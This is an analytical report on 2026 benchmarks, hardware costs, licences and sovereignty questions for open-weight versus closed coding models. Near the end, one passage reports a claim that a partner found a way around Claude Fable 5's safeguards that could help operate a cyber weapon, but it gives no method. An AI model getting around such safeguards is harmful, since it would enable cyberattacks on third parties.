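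| AI SWE (held-out) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 39.4 | Opus 5.5, 85.3 | 19.9 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (held-out) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 | Fable 5.2, 72.6 | 52.1 |
| Code Quality (held-out) | 32.1 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 20.4 | Fable 5.2, 51.6 | 19.5 |

In Amazon's table, two of the public tests show gaps of about 40 points, larger than the gaps on two of the three held-out sets. If open-weight models trailed because the held-out tests were secret, the gaps would be small on the public tests and large on the held-out ones. The widest gap of all is on the longest tasks. These results support the suspicion, raised by the PortBench results, that the length and difficulty of the work matter at least as much as whether developers have seen the test.

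Whether a benchmark's tasks are secret probably still has some effect on the gap it shows. K3.1 Pro is 6.6 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE and 26.7 points behind it on AI SWE. The contrast is even clearer for DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash. Moonshot's table puts it first on DeepSWE with 77.0%, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 74.2%, but on ExpertCrowd-SWE, whose tasks are mostly secret, it solved about half as many as Opus 5.5. A model can hardly be both better than Opus 5.5 at ordinary software work and half as good at it, so DeepSWE either overstates the ability of open-weight models or no longer measures what separates the leaders.

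Amazon both wrote the held-out tasks and trained Ergo, which is a reason for caution about Ergo's column in the table. Ergo beats K3.1 Pro on all three held-out sets but loses to it on three of the four public tests. Moonshot may have tuned K3.1 Pro to public tests, or Amazon may have trained Ergo on work that resembles the held-out tasks, without using the tasks themselves. The scores in the table aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The comparison between K3.1 Pro and the closed models is less exposed to this problem because Amazon made none of those models. Amazon's Terminal-Bench score for K3.1 Pro is also close enough to the scores others got to suggest that Amazon ran the model properly.

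Moonshot's own figures also show large gaps. K3.1 Pro scores 31.5% on ProgramBench, against 65.0% for Opus 5.5, 53.5% for Fable 5.1 and 50.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The company reports a lead for K3.1 Pro on SWE-Marathon, a test of extended coding, with 51.7% against 46.3% for Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's internal test of long tasks, K3.1 Pro (61.2%) trails GPT-6 Astra (66.5%) but beats Opus 5.5 (58.5%).

The previous generation of closed models gives a rough idea of the lag. Ergo and K3.1 Pro both score higher than GPT-5.5 on AI SWE, where it scored 55.3%, and about two or three times its 7.3% on the very long tasks. On this evidence, the best open-weight models have passed the closed frontier of April. Amazon did not list the summer's closed models, so we can't tell whether the lag on its tasks is closer to seven months or to two.

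### Company code and real sessions

Other tests use work that developers are unlikely to have trained their models on. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses tasks based on real problems in private code licensed from businesses. In one, an agent has to repair a billing service so that every business on a platform charges the right tax. Some businesses set their own rate, some need a price from an outside tax service, and some customers are exempt. The instructions are short, and the agent has to find the remaining details in the code and the connected tools.

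Each model ran in its maker's harness, except GLM-5.3, which ran in Claude Code. Fable 5.1 solved the task in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%, GLM-5.3 in 28.8% and Kimi K3 in 18.8%. In September, GLM-5.3 was ten points behind the best closed model and 12.6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from the summer. The benchmark has only ten tasks, though, with eight attempts at each, so ten points are eight attempts out of 80. A single task that one model always solves and another model never solves would produce that gap.

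Arena's newer leaderboard, Agent Arena, draws on what happens when people use agents for their own work. 问舟 (2026) explains the method in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet IT Home. Arena judges each session by signs of how it went, rather than by user votes: whether the user confirmed that the task was done, praised the agent or complained, or had to correct it, and whether the agent's terminal commands failed. A randomised method then estimates how much better or worse sessions go with each model than with the average model.

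K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall in early November, after more than 17,500 sessions. Sessions went 5.1% better with it than with the average model, up from 0.9% for K3. The largest change was in the reliability of its terminal commands, where K3 had been 4.5% worse than average and K3.1 Pro was 7.9% better. This supports the Terminal-Bench result, since developers cannot train in advance on users' future requests. K3.1 Pro's weakest result was on confirmed success, where it ranked fourth among open-weight models. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) puts Ergo fourth among open-weight models and 32nd overall.

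Agent Arena covers office work and chat as well as coding, though K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in all three categories. The signals also mix correctness with politeness, because a user may praise a polite agent whose code is wrong. Still, twelve entries ranked above the best open-weight model on a measure based on real use, while Terminal-Bench 4.0 showed a tie. This ranking does not support Brand's view that open-weight models are closer in practice than benchmarks suggest.

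### A closed lead in quantum code

The gap may also show in specialised code, where training data is scarce. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, July 2026) tested models on Qiskit, a Python library for programming quantum computers. Qiskit has changed so much that code written for one version often fails on the next. Rasyidi and Faiz asked the models to solve 50 tasks in each of three versions, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and ran each answer on the version requested.

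Six closed models produced working code 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 31.4% for ten open-weight models. The two researchers call this a clear but incomplete gap. The averages exaggerate it, because the open-weight group includes models much smaller than today's best ones, such as GLM-4.7 Flash, which uses three billion weights per token. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2, scored 49.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.9%. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small closed model, scored below five of the open-weight ones.

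The best open-weight model tested, Kimi K2, dates from July 2025, nine months before the best closed one, Opus 4.7. Rasyidi and Faiz tested none of the open-weight models released since the start of 2026 that lead the coding leaderboards. Part of the gap may also come from when the models' training data ends. A model whose data ends before March 2025 cannot have learned the newest of the three versions, however capable it is, and several of the open-weight models are that old. On the middle version, which nearly every model found hardest, Kimi K2 (42.0%) almost equalled Opus 4.7 (43.3%). The tests also checked only that the code ran and returned something, not that the quantum circuit was correct.

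The study is good evidence that closed models led in this specialised field in the spring, but it provides no evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in November, after K3.1 Pro came out. Few independent tests include both these models and open-weight ones, and even fewer of those tests measure coding.

GDPx, the benchmark that Kan and colleagues launched that month, has 206 tasks in eleven fields. Software engineering is one of them, beside law, finance, chip design and biology, so its overall score measures general ability. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%, and the sixth model scored 10.1%, which leaves every open-weight model on the list at or below that figure. The two leaders would probably score higher still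 without their safety filters, which block some tasks in hacking, biology and alignment. (Moonshot's table has the same complication. It lists the closed models "w/ fallback", a set-up in which a weaker model takes over some requests that the filters catch.)

The model that leads overall is not the best at programming. Kan and colleagues describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the separate index for software work. When an OpenAI model leads a general index, its lead over the best open-weight model may therefore be a poor measure of the gap in code, where open-weight models have to catch up with Anthropic's.

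Amazon's table compares Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro on seven coding tests. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on four, ties it on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and trails it on ProgramBench and AI SWE. Its largest lead is on the very long tasks, 72.6% against 60.1%, so the closed frontier advanced most where open-weight models were already weakest.

None of this means closed models can replace a skilled employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

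### Sixty-four days, then ninety-three

On 3 December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated how far the leading open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. He used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is a general index, not a code test. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the day a closed model first matched its score to the day its weights became public.

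| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days and Ergo's to 177. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, a score Fable 5.1 had been the first to match. Ergo scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached in June. Fable 5.2 led with 368. By this measure the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

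K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag includes 12 days in which Moonshot sold access to the model but had not yet published its weights. Kimi K3's weights also came out 11 days after its launch. For people willing to use Moonshot's own service, K3.1 Pro's lag was 52 days. The full 64 days applies to laboratories that have to run the model themselves and to customers of other inference providers, which could not offer it until the weights were public.

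The estimates for Llama 3.1 405B show how much these numbers depend on the tests. Raschka's method puts it 71 days behind, level with GPT-4o. Epoch AI's November 2024 report put the gap at about 16 months, counting from the first version of GPT-4. The figures differ because Llama matched a different closed model on each set of tests.

Raschka avoided Artificial Analysis' better-known Intelligence Index because its tests change from version to version. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 in June, and by October Kimi K3, released a month after it, scored 44 on a later version. The index is still useful for comparing models at a single date. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the launch-day scores: 55 for K3.1 Pro, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 53 for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Willison thought no open-weight model had come so close to the top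 before. Six weeks later, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

The Intelligence Index is not a code test either, but it includes coding tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists ten tests, of which Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode concern programming. K3.1 Pro scored 11 points more than K3 on the index and 54 points more on Terminal-Bench. If the ten tests counted equally, which they may not, Terminal-Bench alone would account for about half of the rise. Much of the excitement in October about a general model nearly catching up was about its result on this one coding test.

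### The line that reached zero on 3 December

In June 2026 a founder of the AI company Doubleword published the forecast *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). For each month, it calculated how much earlier closed models had reached the best open-weight model's score on the Intelligence Index. This lag had shrunk since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the monthly values, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December.

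Dborin did not believe it. He repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run and averaged the lags. The average stayed almost flat at just under five months for the whole period, and on most of the benchmarks the lag grew moderately. The two calculations used the same company's data but supported opposite conclusions, and he argued that the forecast depends on which one is used.

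The lag was not zero on the forecast date. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for that same day, but on a different index. On the index Dborin used, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points below the top score. The lag came closest to zero at K3.1 Pro's launch in October, when only Opus 5.5 was ahead among the models Willison lists. On that index the lag was then probably shorter than Raschka's 64 days, since K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5.1.

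A straight line was a poor choice for the lag, which grows between strong open-weight releases and drops at each one, so a fitted line depends heavily on where in that cycle the data stops. The lag had already risen by June. yaroslavvb, who measured it at each release on the same index, found a record low of 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, followed by 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June. A line that passes zero also predicts that open-weight models will be further ahead each month, which they could not achieve by following closed ones.

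Coding was the exception among Dborin's benchmarks. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two. That trend held up better than the headline date, at least on similar public tests. In the autumn, K3.1 Pro tied for the lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and was ahead on DeepSWE, leaving almost no lag on those two tests. It was far behind on FrontierSWE, ProgramBench and Amazon's long tasks. Read in June as a forecast, Dborin's coding result would have been roughly right about repository repairs and terminal work, but badly wrong about programs that take an agent many hours to write.

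### Does catch-up time halve in every era?

The second claim came from the research firm SemiAnalysis in August. Cloutier and colleagues say that the eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents all follow the same pattern. A closed laboratory makes a leap, the others work out how it was done, and an open-weight model catches up. They found that this took half as long in each era as in the one before.

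The composite uses four benchmarks for the first era and a new set for each later one. It sets the best result in an era to 100, expresses the others relative to it and averages them with equal weight. Only one of the four tests in the first era, HumanEval, concerned code. Two of the four in the agent era do, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, and the other two cover web research and customer service in a bank. The composite is therefore a general measure, though code now has a larger share.

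In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while Llama 2 70B, the best open-weight model of mid-2023, scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024 with a score of 86. In the second era, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 caught up with the first o1 model after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months with a score of 56.3, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months with a score of 72.4.

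Cloutier and colleagues did much of the measuring themselves, with some care. They ran the open-weight models on software and hardware from each model's time, using the settings its developers recommend. The weakness is the small number of cases. Three eras give only two ratios, and each ratio depends on which models represent the two eras it compares.

The first ratio uses Llama 3.1 405B, which scored ten points above its target, so an earlier open-weight model might already have reached it. Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench. OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, so the catch-up took nearly 17 months with the later Llama and would have taken 13 to 14 with the earlier one. The next catch-up time, 8.5 months, is half of the later Llama's but almost two-thirds of the earlier one's.

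The choice of closed model to measure from matters as much. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' tests, but SemiAnalysis dates the agent era from Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, a cut of less than a third. Starting the era earlier would also lengthen the catch-up time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, and CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, five and a half months later, still trailed Opus 4 on repository repairs.

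Closed companies also began to release models much more often. Cloutier and colleagues give the average interval between releases as 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals, a step they do not take, gives the number of closed releases that fit into each one:

| Era | Caught up with | Catch-up time | Days between closed releases | Closed releases in that time |
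|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nearly 17 months | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1 | 8.5 months | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months | 51 | 2.9 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | 51 | 3.6 |

When the lag is counted in closed releases, open-weight models did not catch up any faster. They arrived two to four closed releases late in every era, and if anything slightly later in the last. The whole field sped up, so a halving of the lag in calendar time does not imply that the gap will soon vanish. If closed companies release twice as often, a follower that is always two or three models behind will seem to catch up twice as fast. This count ignores the size of each improvement, which is probably smaller when releases come every 51 days than when they come every 213.

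Cloutier and colleagues raise the objection that closed companies may now hold models back longer for safety testing, which would make the catch-up time look short. They answer that the practice is old. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Claude Mythos in mid-February, as they assume, Fable followed 114 days later. That is a fair answer on the trend, but it also means that the public figures leave out months of lead in both cases.

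The claim is hard to check against later events because it concerns only the first closed model of an era and what it takes to match it, not the gap on any particular day in between. The same article also reports that Kimi K3 scored higher on SemiAnalysis' composite than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 48 days before K3's weights came out. On Raschka's index, K3 was 95 days behind, level with a closed model from April. Both are general measures, and only the first puts K3 ahead of the best model of June.

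Despite the results of their composite, SemiAnalysis' staff still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it, such as Claude Code. They also attributed the mismatch to the public benchmarks, which developers can train their models to do well on.

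## What it takes to run an open code model on one's own machines

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that came closest to the leading closed models in autumn 2026, but few people own a machine that can run it. The open-weight models that fit on a single graphics card are about a hundred times smaller and lag further behind the closed ones. For a university laboratory or a school, the small models' lag matters more than K3.1 Pro's.

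### The memory sum

A model's size is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes. BF16, a 16-bit format that developers often use, takes two bytes per weight, so K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights come to 5.6 terabytes (TB). At four bits, or half a byte, they come to 1.4 TB. 问舟 gives both figures and warns that people who can download a model may still be far from able to run it locally.

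Users can't count on quantisation to reduce the size much further. Kimi K3, which has the same number of weights, is a 1.56 TB download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot AI had already compressed the model before publishing it.

A data-centre GPU such as NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB of memory. Five of them could just hold 1.4 TB, but K3's actual file needs six, and the full 5.6 TB would need twenty. The model also needs memory to store intermediate results for every token it has read, and K3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens. In practice, the smallest sensible purchase is a standard server with eight GPUs and 2.3 TB of GPU memory. Dell's copy of the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists one compatible Dell machine, the XE9780 with B300 GPUs. Buyers are not limited to NVIDIA, since Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Atlas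 A3 and Ascend 950 systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At an assumed $40,000 each, eight chips would cost $320,000, not including the rest of the server, electricity or cooling.

Computers whose CPU and GPU share one large memory are a cheaper option. In January 2026, Willison wrote in one of his *13 posts tagged “kimi”* that two $10,000 Mac Studios could probably run Kimi K2.5, a 595 GB model. K3's file is 2.6 times as large, so it would need at least four such machines, and they would serve one person slowly.

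Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is smaller but still far too large for an ordinary computer. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum at 217 GB. If GLM-5.3 has about as many weights as GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion, that minimum allows only 2.3 bits per weight. Z.ai publishes the model at 8 bits per weight, which would take about 750 GB.

### Why idle weights still need memory

K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights for each token, less than 4% of the total. As in other mixture-of-experts models, a small routing network at each layer picks the blocks that will process the token. The choice depends on the token and the text before it, so there is no way to tell in advance which blocks the next token will need. Over a long answer, the model uses many of them.

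The software could leave the idle blocks on a disk and fetch them when needed, but that would be very slow. At four bits, 104 billion weights take up 52 GB. A fast solid-state drive reads perhaps 10 GB a second, so each token could take about five seconds and a 1,000-token answer almost an hour and a half. (The true figure would be somewhat better, because every token uses some of the same weights, and those could stay in memory.)

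The design therefore reduces computation but not memory use. An ordinary model of the same size would do about 27 times as much computation per token. This suits a company that serves thousands of people at once, because their requests together use most of the blocks. A single user needs the same 1.4 TB of memory but leaves nearly all of it idle.

### Models that fit on one card

The best-known local code models come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen3.8-27B, released on 14 August 2026, has 27 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. Popular AI (2026), in *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, gives practical memory sizes, which are larger than the weights alone because the conversation needs room too:

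| Precision | Weights alone | Practical graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 13.5 GB | 24 GB works, 32 GB is comfortable |
| 8-bit | 27 GB | 48 GB |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 54 GB | 72 GB |

The first row covers gaming cards, including the RTX 3090, which has 24 GB and dates from 2020.

Speed is the other limit. To produce one token, the card has to read every weight in use from its memory. A workstation card that reads 1,344 GB a second can read Qwen's 13.5 GB at most about 100 times a second, so one user gets no more than about 100 tokens a second unless the software predicts several tokens at once. Mixture-of-experts models of similar size are much faster. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, has 26 billion weights but uses only about three billion per token. It writes about 200 tokens a second on two RTX 3090s, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for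 local coding?* (2026).

Inkling 2 Mini also beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. But it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test on real coding work, because it read the code and never edited a file.

Tests of small models also often fail code that works. In November 2026 InsiderLLM's *Qwen's Coding Model Looked Like the Worst* reported HumanEval scores measured at home on an RTX 3090. The general model Qwen3.6-27B solved 84% of the problems, and the specialised Qwen3-Coder-30B only 61%. Two-thirds of the specialised model's failures were correct programs followed by an explanation, which the test tried to run as code. Counting those as passes would raise its score to about 87%. On MBPP the two models tied, and the specialised one wrote about five times as fast. HumanEval and MBPP are too contaminated to show how either model compares with closed ones, but the failures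 matter when choosing a local model because the same stray text can cause errors in an editor or agent.

The surrounding software, or harness, also affects results. Liu and Han found Qwen3.8-27B weaker in OpenCode than in other harnesses. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, had earlier recommended running the previous version in OpenCode on a MacBook or an RTX card.

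The next size up needs a workstation. Mistral AI's Devstral 2 has 123 billion weights, which take up about 62 GB at four bits each, so it fits on a single 72 GB card. In Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified results, it scored almost 14 points below the best closed model available at its release. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion weights and takes up about 142 GB at four bits each, which fits on several cards or a Mac with enough memory. Its successor, V4.1 Flash, scored 42.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot's table, slightly above GLM-5.3.

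Heavy quantisation does real harm to a model. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) tried a 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B on a Mac Studio and described the result as "brain damage". Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, reports milder problems from daily use at his small software company. Qwen sometimes loops endlessly or invents things, most often when it is compressed to fit a consumer card. He finds the model useful but doesn't trust it to work unsupervised.

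### How far behind one card is

The only systematic estimate of how far open-weight models on consumer hardware lag behind closed ones dates from August 2025. Epoch AI found that open-weight models that run on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate uses four general measures (science questions, broad knowledge, an index of overall ability and users' votes), so it is not specific to code.

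In Epoch AI's data, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' general index. The first closed model to reach that level was OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 55 six months earlier. GPT-5 came out a week after the Qwen model and scored 69, 16 points higher.

Epoch AI expects the real lag to be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. It has since updated its figure for open-weight models of any size, but not the one for consumer hardware. In 2025 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three and a half months on average, and single-card models trailed by 6 to 12 months, roughly three to eight months more. By 2026 the lag for the best open-weight models was four months. If small models have stayed as far behind the large ones, then by a rough estimate a good single-card model now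 arrives about seven months to a year after the closed models it matches.

That estimate rests on many assumptions and describes general ability rather than coding. The lag is probably longer for the work that coding agents do, since even the largest open-weight models fall furthest behind on long tasks. Migdał's impression fits the upper end of the range. He found that Qwen 3.6 could do a kind of constrained writing that had needed OpenAI's very expensive GPT-4.5 a year earlier. Measuring the lag for code would require running a 27-billion-weight model and the previous year's closed models on a held-out test such as CAISI's PortBench.

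A programming school can probably accept a year's lag because beginners' exercises are short, but a laboratory that wants an agent to rebuild a large program will notice the lag every day.

### Own machine, rented machine or provider

People who can't run a model on their own hardware can rent machines by the hour or buy access from an inference provider. The three ways differ in more than price:

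| | Own hardware | Rented machines | Inference provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at the start, then electricity and upkeep | By the hour, used or not | By the token |
| Privacy | Prompts and code stay in the building | Data sits on the rental company's machines; the model's maker sees none of it | The provider processes every prompt; some promise not to store them |
| Control over the version | Complete, as long as someone keeps the file | Complete while the rental lasts, and the user can keep the file | The provider chooses the precision and software, and can drop the model |

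Price comparisons between open-weight and closed models usually concern the last column. The most careful example is CAISI's April 2026 evaluation. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro and did not cost much more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It then compared what the two models cost on tasks both had solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

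The range comes partly from how the two companies charge. These are the prices per million tokens that CAISI used:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the service has already processed (cached) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

An agent resends its whole history at every step, so most of its input is cached. A session with two million cached tokens, 100,000 new ones and 20,000 of output would cost 27 cents with V4 and 32 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Without the cached tokens, it would cost 24 cents with V4 and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 is therefore cheaper for agent work but more expensive for single questions about a long document. Actual costs also differ because one model may write far more tokens than the other.

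CAISI left PortBench out of its comparison because its method could not handle partial credit, so SWE-bench Verified was the only programming test. The comparison also used DeepSeek's list prices for V4, although CAISI itself had run the model on rented GPUs. It therefore shows what V4 costs as a service, but not what it costs to run on one's own machines.

Prices vary even more among open-weight models. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), adds these to get $12 for a million of each. That is 16 times what either DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or MiniMax M3.1 Flash costs off-peak, and eight times DeepSeek's peak price.

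At those prices, buying hardware for K3.1 Pro makes financial sense only for heavy users. The $320,000 for eight GPUs would pay for about 27 billion input tokens and the same number of output tokens. To use that up in three years, each person in a laboratory of 20 would have to generate 1.8 million tokens every working day. This calculation also assumes that prices stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of five to ten each year, including on software engineering tests.

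A small card doesn't easily pay for itself either. An RTX 5090 cost $2,500 in 2025, which would buy 3.3 billion input tokens and 3.3 billion output tokens from V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices. At 200 tokens a second, a card would need more than six months of continuous use to generate that much output, although serving several requests at once would speed it up. But Ellis recovered the price of his RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, within two or three months from one specific business use. Whether a card pays for itself depends on which service it replaces and how many hours a day it runs.

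Renting GPUs suits work that comes in bursts, such as a research experiment with a deadline. At an assumed $5 per GPU per hour, an eight-GPU server costs $960 a day. K3.1 Pro costs $12 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens, so the same money buys 80 million of each. Below that daily volume, paying a provider is cheaper. The 15-hour check that Moonshot designed for Kimi's providers needs two such servers and would cost $1,200 at the same rate.

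Running a model locally can be worth paying more than a provider charges, because it keeps data private and makes it possible to rerun old experiments. A small model on a local graphics card offers both benefits for the price of a good laptop.

### What the licences restrict

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences were written for ordinary software. They let anyone use, change and sell what they cover, as long as copies keep the licence text and copyright notices. Apache also grants rights to the contributors' patents. Qwen3.8-27B has an Apache licence, and the model card of Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash lists an MIT licence.

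Several developers have released their strongest models under their own licences. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence plus one paragraph, which requires the makers of very large products to display the name "Kimi K2". Maffulli (2025) raised this clause on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. Badgeware licences force users to show a brand. With K3, Moonshot stopped calling the licence a modified MIT and restricted who may sell access to the model. K3.1 Pro also has its own licence (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), and so does *GLM-5.3*.

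| Model | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Keep the notices |
| Kimi K2 | MIT with one added paragraph | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in revenue in 12 months need a separate agreement |
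| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax's own | Commercial use needs written permission |

(The MiniMax entry comes from a summary by the website BestHub, which adds that MiniMax counts paid products and fine-tuned versions as commercial use.)

K3's clause doesn't apply to laboratories or schools that run the model for themselves, but it affects them indirectly through the providers they might buy from. The $20 million threshold is measured against a provider's total revenue, including its affiliates'. Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Nearly all providers therefore need Moonshot's consent.

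That may weaken competition among providers serving the same model, which is one of the main advantages of open weights. When K3's weights came out, seven providers offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* (2026) also matches Moonshot's price. Similar costs or the agreements could explain the matching prices.

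Buying through a provider can add conditions. Databricks forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their output to train or improve a competing product or AI system. This matters for research on distillation, because DeepSeek-R1's licence allows this use. Hosting pages can also describe licences incorrectly or be out of date. NVIDIA lists K3 under a "Modified MIT License", a name Moonshot had dropped, so users have to read the licence that comes with the weights to know what is allowed.

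## Technological sovereignty: who can use, change and replace these models

Technological sovereignty is the ability of a state or institution to use, change and replace a technology without another party's permission. The argument that open-weight models provide it is that software work now depends on models few organisations can build, and the maker of a closed model can cut off a customer or its government can order it to. Nobody can take back weights a customer has already downloaded, so, on this argument, a state that depends on software should keep copies of good open-weight models and machines to run them.

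### How hard a model is to replace

Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 on American companies that use Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months.

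Programmers can switch models much faster. A harness such as OpenCode works with many models, so switching takes minutes, although the new model may need different prompts. Losing every closed model at once would be more serious, mainly for very long tasks, where open-weight models are furthest behind.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that same week. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

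Buying through a cloud company did not protect customers' access. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

The two sides disagreed about the reason, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that would let people operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

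The legal basis was uncertain too. This kind of letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the industry had relied on department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote use of software was not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but customers had lost the models within hours, and a lawsuit takes far longer.

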